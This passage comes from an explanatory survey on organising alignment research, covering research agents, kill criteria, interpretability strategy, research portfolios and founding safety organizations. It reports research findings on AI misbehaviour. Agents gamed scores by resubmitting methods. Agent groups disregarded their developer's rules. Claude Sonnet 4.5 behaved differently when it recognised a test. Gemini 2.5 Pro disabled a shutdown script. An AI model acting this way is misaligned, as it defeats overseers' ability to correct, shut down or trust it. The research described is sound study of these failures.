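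The five agents posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard, so they didn't have to talk in pairs, and adding a sixth agent would not have required five more conversations. In a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The people also may not have been the strongest in the field. Still, giving the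 agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which is harder to explain by the people's inability to revise.

The other main caveat is that the study covers only failures that existing tests can measure, and those tests only imperfectly reflect how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. They found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

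An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. Checking their work would cost more, because a person who spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 proposals would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A small team with many agents would probably spend less time running experiments and more time designing tests and deciding which results to trust.

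#### When there is no score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

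The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and saw nearly all the same failures.

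In the MATS programme's terms, these agents were good iterators and poor connectors. Once the lie-detector researchers had a reliable way to score the detector, they could let agents tune it. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as a lie, and whether a model trained to lie resembles one that learned to lie by itself.

The graders could easily tell that the two papers were bad. A more polished paper with a hidden mistake would be more dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then become confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

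#### Groups of agents

Adding agents to check each other may not solve the problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups of agents with assigned roles. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the rules of behaviour the model's developer had trained it to follow. In one, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

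On average, the groups met the business goals better than single agents did but followed the rules less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a task tended to lose sight of rules that applied to the whole. In the ten tasks that involved advising a business, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. An agent working alone would have ended the project by refusing. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference in rule-following, and simple forms of review between agents did not eliminate the difference.

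Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the rules conflicted with the goal. Their main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and none of the tasks was alignment research. But research agents face similar conflicts when a shortcut would raise their score. A manager who divides a project among them may leave each with too little context to see that the shortcut is a problem. Shen and colleagues recommend testing the group as a whole, because an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

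## Scoping and stopping projects, and dividing effort between agendas

A small group whose AI agents can run hundreds of experiments in six days can start more projects than it has time to check, so it has to decide which ones to stop. The decision depends on how likely each project is to succeed and what its staff would do instead. A group may reasonably continue a struggling project for another year if nobody has a better idea, or end one that is going well if its staff could do something more useful.

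### Scope, milestones and kill criteria

A project's scope is the question its members want to answer and the nearby questions they agree not to pursue. A milestone is a result the project should reach by a stated date. A kill criterion is a condition under which the team will stop, and the team writes it down before starting.

The five lie-detector researchers might limit their scope to false statements and leave out models that mislead people by omission. Their milestone could be a detector that, by month six, catches 80% of the lies told by a small model not used in developing it, and wrongly flags at most 1% of honest answers. Their kill criterion could be that by month nine, no version of the detector beats a second model that reads the conversation and guesses whether the first is lying. If they miss the milestone, they discuss what to change. If they meet the kill criterion, they stop,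 even if they see reasons to continue. Agreeing on this condition is easier at the beginning, when nobody has nine months of work to defend.

A badly chosen kill criterion can end work on a good idea after one failed attempt. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes that someone who tries a broad approach once may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. He therefore asks why each attempt failed, because the reason may rule out many similar attempts or suggest a way around the obstacle. He once spent months on a series of approaches before realizing that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data he had after a couple of weeks.

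If the lie detector misses lies because the researchers gave it too few examples, only that attempt has failed. But the researchers have grounds to doubt the idea itself if three different detectors all respond to the topic of a sentence rather than whether it is false, and ten times as much data makes no difference.

### Which part to do first

Steinhardt's rule is to start a project with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. He used to start with the easy parts, as most people do, and often reached the hard part only to find an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the easy parts he had finished.

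Suppose a project succeeds only if both of its parts succeed. Part A takes one week and has a 0.3 chance of success. Part B takes four weeks and has a 0.9 chance. A team that starts with A continues to B only 30% of the time, so it spends an average of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 weeks. A team that starts with B spends an average of 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks. The project succeeds 27% of the time in either order, and the second team spends all of its extra time on projects that fail.

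More generally, suppose A takes *a* weeks and succeeds with chance *p*, and B takes *b* weeks and succeeds with chance *q*. Starting with A takes *a* + *pb* weeks on average, and starting with B takes *b* + *qa*. A should come first when (1 − *p*)/*a* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*b*. In the example, these ratios are 0.7 per week for A and 0.025 for B.

Even when a project has many parts, the team only has to sort them by this ratio, because swapping two neighbouring parts that are in the wrong order saves time on average. Steinhardt writes that the calculation becomes unmanageable for such projects, since ten parts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but sorting avoids having to compare all of them.

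The calculation assumes that people discover a failure only when they reach the end of a part. Steinhardt's alternative measure assumes that a failure can show up at any moment. A part that takes time *t* and succeeds with chance *p* then has a failure rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t*, and the part with the highest rate should be done first. The two measures can disagree, as in his example of an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first measure favors starting with the easy task, because that saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting with the hard task. The second favors starting with the hard task, which has a slightly higher failure rate (0.0038 per minute against 0.0035). Real estimates are too rough for such small differences to matter, as Steinhardt more or less acknowledges.

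He expects a larger gain from testing each part with little effort before carrying out any of them. A researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some before preparing the rest. Someone building a system with a difficult component can temporarily substitute a version that is given the correct answers. If the system still fails, building the real component won't fix it.

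The last part of the lie-detector plan is probably the riskiest, because a detector developed on models that people trained to lie may not recognize lies that a model learned to tell by itself. As a cheat, the five could spend the first month collecting a few hundred natural lies from an open model and training a detector directly on those. If even that detector failed on new lies from the same model, they could stop the project and save more than a year.

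Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted these habits, and finished a project every four months afterwards. Other things in his work also changed, so his record is weak evidence of how much the habits help. The arithmetic holds if a team can tell roughly which parts are likely to fail.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into readable features. Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so the team couldn't check its results against one. It reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help expose a deceptive model, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler tools could not.

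Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. They chose the task of recognizing when a user wants a chatbot's help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property directly from a model's activity. The team expected a classifier that could use only a few readable features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

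The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are wording meant to get past a model's refusals. The team kept two jailbreaks out of the training data. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example in a request to put it into capital letters.

The linear probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Those that used around 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

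Smith and colleagues then tested whether they had simply trained their autoencoders badly. They retrained them from scratch on conversations, adjusted the existing ones in several ways, and compared two methods of choosing the features. Adjusting the existing autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap to the probe. The team still could not tell whether the idea or their attempt had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of features, or better autoencoders might find features that theirs had missed. They wrote that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

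The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had learned from their features that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. It then fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. They also relied on similar findings from other projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, including spotting bad data. In a blog post about that work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method for comparison. These findings are not wholly independent of DeepMind's,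 because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. But the researchers had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the simple methods, which makes bias a less likely explanation.

The team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders but to keep using them as a tool. It said it might return to that research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the main flaws of sparse autoencoders. It also listed what it would do instead, including comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. This was a good way to make the decision, because the team only had to show that its people had better things to do, even if sparse autoencoders were still useful.

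### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

The team could have reached this decision sooner. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) attributes the delay to "significant tactical errors" in how the team measured progress. For much of 2024, the team tried to improve the trade-off between how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity and how few features it uses at a time. Its designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the features to be useful.

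A later experiment suggests that the measure was a poor guide. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but a team that looked only at reconstruction would not have noticed the problem.

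The DeepMind team now judges most projects by a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal involving future ones. One such goal is to stop models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in some of Anthropic's tests, partly because it was good at recognizing them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The most effective direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't find a better one.

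The team sets a time limit on projects driven by curiosity and aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days, the researchers ask what the main idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings, preferably with someone outside the project. If they can't find such a task, they should stop or give themselves one more fixed period, but not a third.

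The team also tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, and the model then always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any of their specialized tools.

#### Objections to the pragmatic approach

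*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a friendly review, warns that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down "I should lie now". Such a detector could pass the five researchers' month-six milestone and still be useless against a model that lies strategically. The researchers would need to change the test regularly and have someone else try to defeat the detector.

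*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and a score side by side, because they eventually prioritize the score. That is overstated, since the team's proxy tasks include predicting how a model's behaviour will change if someone alters its prompt, which is a fair test of understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a stronger objection, arguing that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, just as Newton could not have explained the benefits of mechanics before inventing it.

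The DeepMind post itself contains some of the best evidence for this objection. It describes an Anthropic-led project that began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to the character. They could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project too soon, and the DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for proxy tasks. The team replies that these researchers had good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration finds something, and most researchers have less of both.

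Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that the team had changed course too late. He had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years and thought the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He may be right, but the decision looks more obvious now than it did in 2024, when the method had just worked on a commercial model.

### Stopping slow work too early

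A deadline is useful only if missing it is evidence that the idea is bad. Suppose one idea in ten is sound. In a fast experimental field, a sound idea might produce an encouraging result within two weeks 80% of the time, and an unsound one might do so by luck 5% of the time. After two weeks without such a result, the chance that the idea is sound falls from 10% to about 2%, and the researcher should probably move on. Now suppose that in a theoretical field, a sound idea produces a result that early only 20% of the time. After two weeks without one, the chance that the idea is sound falls only to just under 9%. A researcher who stopped then would have learned almost nothing about the idea.

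The DeepMind team accepts that work with slower feedback needs a longer time limit. It also thinks that many researchers continue unproductive work for too long and few give up too early. That may be true in interpretability, where an experiment can take an afternoon, but it is less plausible in mathematical theory, where a researcher who needs a grant every year may never finish a difficult argument.

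A theorist can set kill criteria that do not depend on a deadline, such as finding a counterexample to the main conjecture or seeing three different approaches fail for the same reason. Steinhardt advises theorists to look for counterexamples and simplified cases early, which may take days even when a proof would take years. This would catch some wrong theories, though it wouldn't make finding a correct one any faster.

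Slow work can also have intermediate measures of progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), writing for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up, a full understanding of how neural networks work. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to be simpler inside, but it does show measurable steps towards a distant goal. Gao adds that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of.

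He also argues that understanding why a safety method works helps predict when it will stop working, such as on a new kind of AI system. A short proxy task on today's models can't measure that advantage. One commenter on Gao's post suggested that a research direction should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, the two-week limit would be a bad way to choose between slow agendas, though still sensible for choosing the next experiment within one.

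The opposite danger is that people can defend any theory indefinitely by saying it needs more time. A funder could reasonably give a theorist three years without deadlines, agree on what kind of obstacle would end the work sooner, and ask a critic who did not choose the project to judge it at the end. The funder would still have to look beyond any single project to decide how many to support.

### How ARPA-E changed and ended projects

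Congress told ARPA-E, the American energy agency, to set milestones and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects if such milestones are not achieved" (quoted in Prysmian's *Insight Issue 2*, 2022). Staff could end a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data on many projects to study how staff used these powers.

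Program directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, changed projects often, especially their timelines. They responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their time or budget cut were less likely to produce short-term results than uncut projects of about the same final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that a public funder can get more from its money if it accepts high risks at the start and then manages projects actively.

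The cut projects did worse than projects of similar final size, so their smaller size alone does not explain the difference. This is consistent with staff having correctly identified weak projects. But a cut can also do damage, since a team that loses half its budget has already hired people and bought equipment for a larger plan. Short-term results also can't show whether staff ended work that would have produced useful results ten years later. And most ARPA-E projects develop technology that engineers can measure, such as by the cost of a battery, while alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as good performance.

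Being able to stop a project makes it easier to start a risky one. A funder that has to pay for three years of every project it approves will avoid an idea with a 10% chance of success, but if it can stop after six months, it risks only a sixth of the money.

### Dividing people between agendas

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar choice in his 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. He argued that when nobody can reliably estimate which of several designs will be best, it may be cheaper to start more than one and choose between them after some early work. The case for this is strongest when the early stages cost little compared with the later ones and provide a lot of information about which design is better.

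In a 2017 blog post, *Portfolio approach to AI safety research*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that different teams should start from different assumptions, for example about how closely future AI would resemble present AI, because researchers were trying to make future systems safe without knowing how they would work. Some of the work would be useless, but at least some of the teams would be more likely to be right.

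Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) lays out scenarios that differ in how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, existing training methods may be nearly enough. If it is hard but possible, the field needs a large scientific effort. If it is close to impossible, safety researchers are most useful collecting evidence of this and warning people. Some work is useful in more than one case. For example, a good test for deception helps to improve a model if alignment is solvable, or supplies evidence for a warning if it isn't.

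#### Twelve researchers and two agendas

Suppose an institute has twelve researchers to divide between two agendas. The first monitors AI systems by reading their written reasoning, and assumes that future systems will still do their important reasoning in text. The second uses probes on their internal activity, and assumes that systems will stop writing their reasoning down but their internals will remain readable. The assumptions can't both hold, and the institute gives the first a 0.6 chance and the second 0.3, leaving a 0.1 chance that neither method works. If an agenda's assumption holds, *n* researchers working on it have a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of success, so each extra person helps less than the last.

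If all twelve work on written reasoning, the institute's chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹²), or 0.43. If nine work on written reasoning and three on probes, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9⁹) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9³), or 0.45. An even split gives 0.42, which is lower than if all twelve work on written reasoning.

The result changes if the assumptions are independent, so that future systems could both write down their reasoning and have readable internals. The table gives the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

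| Researchers on written reasoning / probes | Only one assumption can hold | Assumptions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 9 / 3 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 6 / 6 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Moving three people to probes reduces the chance of success from monitoring written reasoning by 0.063 and gives probes a 0.081 chance of success. If only one assumption can hold, probes succeed only where monitoring written reasoning would have failed, so the institute gains the full 0.081. If the assumptions are independent, there is a 0.030 chance that both agendas succeed. The institute needs only one success, so probes add just 0.051 to its overall chance, less than the 0.063 it gave up.

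A second agenda is therefore most valuable when it would work in the situations where the main one fails. Two teams that rely on the same assumption offer much less protection, even if their agendas have different names. Whether to divide effort also depends on the number of researchers. With 24 researchers, dividing them 15 and 9 beats keeping them together, by 0.66 to 0.55 if only one agenda's assumption can hold and by 0.57 to 0.55 if the assumptions are independent. A small institute can thus reasonably specialize, even though the field as a whole should not.

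The example leaves out what Nelson considered most important, that people learn as they go. Suppose the 0.43 and 0.45 are the chances of success for one year's work, and the twelve could spend the first three months finding out which assumption holds. They would have nine researcher-years left, all for the right agenda, and their chance of success would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or 0.55. No division of the staff could improve their chances as much. Real tests are rarely so decisive, but work that could change the plan should still come early, just as it should within a single project.

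There is some evidence that real laboratories benefit from such learning. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, used a simulation to estimate that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations if they had never explored. This result comes from a model of the labs' behaviour, not an experiment, and the study did not look at alignment research.

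#### What DeepMind's team chose

The DeepMind interpretability team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, rather than trying to cover every possibility as Anthropic proposed in 2023. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives soon. It describes trying to understand models completely as one of several bets the field should make, but mostly leaves that work to others.

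This is a reasonable choice for one team, provided that others pursue the remaining approaches. Gao's work at OpenAI suggests that some do, and a reader of his post welcomed the difference between the two companies. But nobody is responsible for how effort is divided across the field. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability. The DeepMind team thinks more researchers should join them, but finds it hard to tell whether the ambitious approach is overcrowded. If every organization sees the same discouraging results and follows its own advantage, they could all leave an agenda in the same year, although each would have preferred somebody to stay.

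### Who decides

The research lead usually makes the first decision about a project. Leads know the most about why an experiment failed, but they also have the most to lose by stopping, and they tend to continue too long. The DeepMind team shows that leads can avoid this. Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability, which he once shared, "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. It probably helped that his team could stop working on sparse autoencoders without losing their jobs. A doctoral student with half a thesis on the subject, or a start-up that had raised money to sell the technique, would have found the same evidence harder to accept.

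A manager in charge of several projects is less attached to each one and can offer people other work. But managers understand the details less well, so they often judge by missed deadlines and visible results, which is hardest on theorists. The ARPA-E data suggest that staff who respond mainly to poor performance may also be slow to give more money to a project that is doing unexpectedly well.

Committees are better at comparing agendas, because their members can correct each other's enthusiasms. But when they average their opinions, an idea that two members love and two dislike loses to one that everybody finds acceptable. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that ARPA-E's programme directors instead preferred proposals that divided the expert reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. Committees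 may also find it hard to stop projects, because someone has to propose ending a colleague's work at a meeting, while a small extension offends nobody.

An organization can give a committee, a research lead and a manager each the decision they are least likely to get wrong. The committee could set the share of staff for each agenda once a year and ask which assumptions nobody is covering. The research lead could write the conditions for stopping a project, because they know best what a real failure would look like. The manager could then hold the lead to those conditions, and should have other work ready for the team if the project stops. The five lie-detector researchers, who have no manager, could ask a researcher from another group to read their results in month nine and tell them whether the results meet their condition for stopping.

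## Founding new organizations

Researchers who can't persuade an existing organization to take up their agenda can start their own. In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had launched Apollo Research a few months earlier, argued that many more people in AI safety should start organizations. He admitted that he was biased, and that in a normal field most people would do better to join an existing group and learn there.

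### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn's main claims were that the field turns away many capable people, that existing organizations grow too slowly to employ them, and that little is lost if a new organization fails.

He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every available place. The low figure included only people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the high figure included those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He had no solid method and relied on his impressions of Apollo's first hiring round and of people whom other employers and training programmes had rejected, and on what employers told him. The number of rejections is a poor measure of unused talent because one person can be rejected several times.

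Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) gives better numbers on people entering the field. It reports that the training programme MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. One commenter objected that a prestigious programme attracts people who mainly want a well-paid machine-learning job, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence that the field is wasting good safety researchers. This is fair, but this year's fellowships will also produce several times as many people as there are full-time jobs in the field, by most counts. Hobbhahn's claim probably still holds for junior researchers who can run experiments, but it does not hold for senior ones, whom employers say they can't find.

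To judge how fast the field should grow, Hobbhahn compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. He estimated that 100 to 500 people were then working on alignment full-time, so the field would have to grow about a thousandfold to match either project. He expected transformative AI by 2033 and concluded that the field should grow tenfold every two years. He thought existing organizations could perhaps grow tenfold in four years, but not in two.

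At Hobbhahn's preferred growth rate, the field would have had 1,000 to 5,000 people by autumn 2025, but McAleese counted about 600 in technical safety research then. So Hobbhahn was right that existing organizations would not grow that fast. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a weak reason to think they should have, since most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent would be for alignment.

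Existing organizations also have more room to grow than they did in 2023, because donors have given some of them, including METR and FAR.AI, enough money to expand. The commenter on Kidd's essay argued that anyone who just wants a larger field should join an organization like FAR.AI and help it hire. Kidd doubts that a good founder would achieve more that way. He says the number of working researchers is growing by 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be six times larger in eight years, but he wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger.

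#### What a failure costs

Hobbhahn thought new organizations would be worth funding even if more than half of them failed. Many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety, and after a failure they could take their new skills to another organization.

Ronak Mehta, the founder of Coordinal Research, left a job as a machine-learning engineer in autumn 2024 to build software that would run safety experiments automatically. He split with two co-founders, one after the other, and raised $125,000 from investors. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, citing too little research experience. By then, much of what he had built was available in AI companies' own coding tools.

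The investors lost little by the standards of the field. Mehta lost more, because he had spent about 18 months, partly on his own savings, doing work that he thought would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. He applied to METR but did not pass its work trial, and took contract work instead. He says he learned a great deal. This is only one case, but founders evidently lose more than donors when an organization fails, and the loss is greatest when the founder is a senior researcher whom other organizations wanted to hire.

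#### Agendas, mentors and harm

Hobbhahn also answered several objections, including that the field lacked good research agendas rather than organizations. He said a new group could spend its first year repeating published work or taking on projects that other organizations wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas from there.

Others said the field lacked mentors and managers. Hobbhahn pointed out that all senior researchers were once junior, and that people with management experience from other fields could mentor from the start. He thought good management was hard but mostly depended on whether an organization made it a priority. Redwood Research's experience of growing too fast suggests he was too optimistic.

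A new organization creates jobs for junior researchers, who are plentiful, but it usually needs at least one senior person to lead them. If that person leaves METR to found it, METR may have to hire fewer juniors. In 2026, this remains the hardest objection to answer.

A safety organization could also do harm by speeding up AI development. Hobbhahn replied that a group with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model near the frontier, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. But a small company can help AI companies improve their models without training its own. Kidd's critic expected many young founders to end up selling training environments, the simulated tasks that AI companies use to train agents. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from the safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic replied that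 the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that more would follow.

### From a trial group to an organization

Hobbhahn advised starting with two to five people who work together for about six months on independent funding. During that time they find out whether they get on and have an agenda worth pursuing, and if not, they disband. A training programme is a good place to try this because it brings many potential colleagues together without a long commitment.

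The next step is a first grant. Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a standard "starter package" for up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 per person to cover a year of salaries, computing, office space and equipment. The five lie-detector researchers would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Mehta's experience supports a sum of that size. He found that, after computing and contractors, $125,000 could not pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. He suspects that very small grants do harm by keeping a project alive without giving it enough to succeed.

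New groups often receive their first grant through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes the foundation's money, employs the staff, files the accounts and pays the group's bills. This lets the researchers start work before they have a charity of their own. A sponsor that keeps 7% of a $1 million grant charges the group $70,000, which is probably less than an administrator would cost. The sponsor also has legal control of the money and can refuse to spend it on something it considers too risky. LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists Ashgro, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Rethink Priorities among the organizations that offer this service.

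If the group wants to become independent, it has to decide whether to be a nonprofit or a company. Mehta and his co-founder put off this choice for months, until Mehta grew impatient and registered a company in a single day. He later concluded that investors mainly wanted security products, while nonprofits effectively had to convince one large funder.

#### How METR and Apollo started

METR began as a team inside another research organization. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to set up an evaluation team, ARC Evals, at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In December 2023 the team became a separate charity and took the name METR. Barnes could test models and build a reputation for more than a year before her team needed its own board and accounts. Few founders can do the same, because they need an organization that will host their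 team and let it leave once it is successful.

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch in May of that year, with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. It had eight researchers and engineers and some starter funding, and it intended to hire once it had closed its funding gap, which it estimated at $1.4 million for the first year. In June it received $1,535,480, according to *Apollo Research* by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That was about $190,000 for each member of the founding team, in the middle of the range Hobbhahn proposed three months later.

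Apollo Research then planned to make two to four job offers on its evaluation team, depending on funding. It asked donors for about $600,000 more in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* and said each new researcher in London would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and visas. Apollo later received a further grant of $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*.

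When Apollo Research left its sponsor to become a company, it had to buy its intellectual property. Founders who expect to do the same should agree with their sponsor at the start on who will own their software and how they can leave. Apollo did tell its donors from the beginning that it might become a company.

Apollo's start was much easier than Coordinal's. Apollo began with eight people who had strong backgrounds in alignment research, so it did not have to find its senior staff after raising the money. Its example therefore does not show that an inexperienced group could raise $1.5 million in a month.

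### Incubators

Incubators help people found organizations by introducing them to possible co-founders, advisers and donors. One incubator, Catalyze Impact, accepts people who don't yet have an idea. According to its *AI safety incubation program applications open*, participants get time to try out possible co-founders, mentoring, a stipend on request, access to the London safety community and introductions to possible funders. Donors can join its seed funding network if they can give at least $15,000 a year, and investors if they can invest at least $20,000, according to its *AI safety seed funding network join as a donor or investor*.

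Catalyze Impact lists 11 organizations from its winter 2024–25 programme. One is Wiser Human, whose founders combine experience in risk management and software engineering. Not all of the organizations are research groups. AI Leadership Collective, for example, runs fellowships for employees of frontier AI companies.

Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* set unusually clear targets for the incubator before its pilot. At least 30% of its organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, and at least 60% of participants would find a co-founder they were still working with four months after the programme. Coordinal's founders met through Catalyze and worked together for about nine months, long enough to meet the co-founder target, but they raised only $125,000. Evidently, a partnership can meet the four-month target and still end before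 its first product.

Seldon Lab takes companies that have a plan but have not yet raised a proper investment round. *Founder Toolkit* describes its programme as 12 weeks long and based in San Francisco. According to Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab*, Seldon Lab claims that its companies have raised more than $10 million and sold products to major AI companies. One or two successful companies could account for almost all of the money raised.

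Halcyon Futures looks for leaders in business, policy and academia, and gives them seed funding, introductions to co-founders and help on their boards. Granted AI, a directory of grants, credits it with incubating 20 organizations, a number that probably comes from Halcyon itself. Kidd names Goodfire and Transluce among those it helped launch. OpenAI chose both as embedded assessors, a sign that they are doing well, but two successes are little evidence about the other 18. Halcyon also chooses accomplished people, some of whom would have succeeded without it.

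Constellation's incubator supports both people who don't yet have an idea and early-stage organizations, according to LessWrong. None of the four incubators seems to have published how many of its organizations still exist, and no outsider has assessed them the way Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp. A survival rate would help donors, but they would learn more if an incubator also tracked the applicants it almost accepted. If half of those applicants founded a lasting organization anyway, the incubator would deserve much less credit for its own successes.

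### Money after Anthropic's share sale

Hobbhahn was unsure in 2023 whether there was enough money for new organizations. Ajeya Cotra, who then made grants at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety. But she warned that someone who read his essay and started an organization might not find it easy to get a grant.

Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 could increase the funding available. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the co-founders' pledged donations at $112 billion. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. If 1% of that went to technical safety research, it would provide $2.3 billion, three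 times the total of all grants in the event table since 2005.

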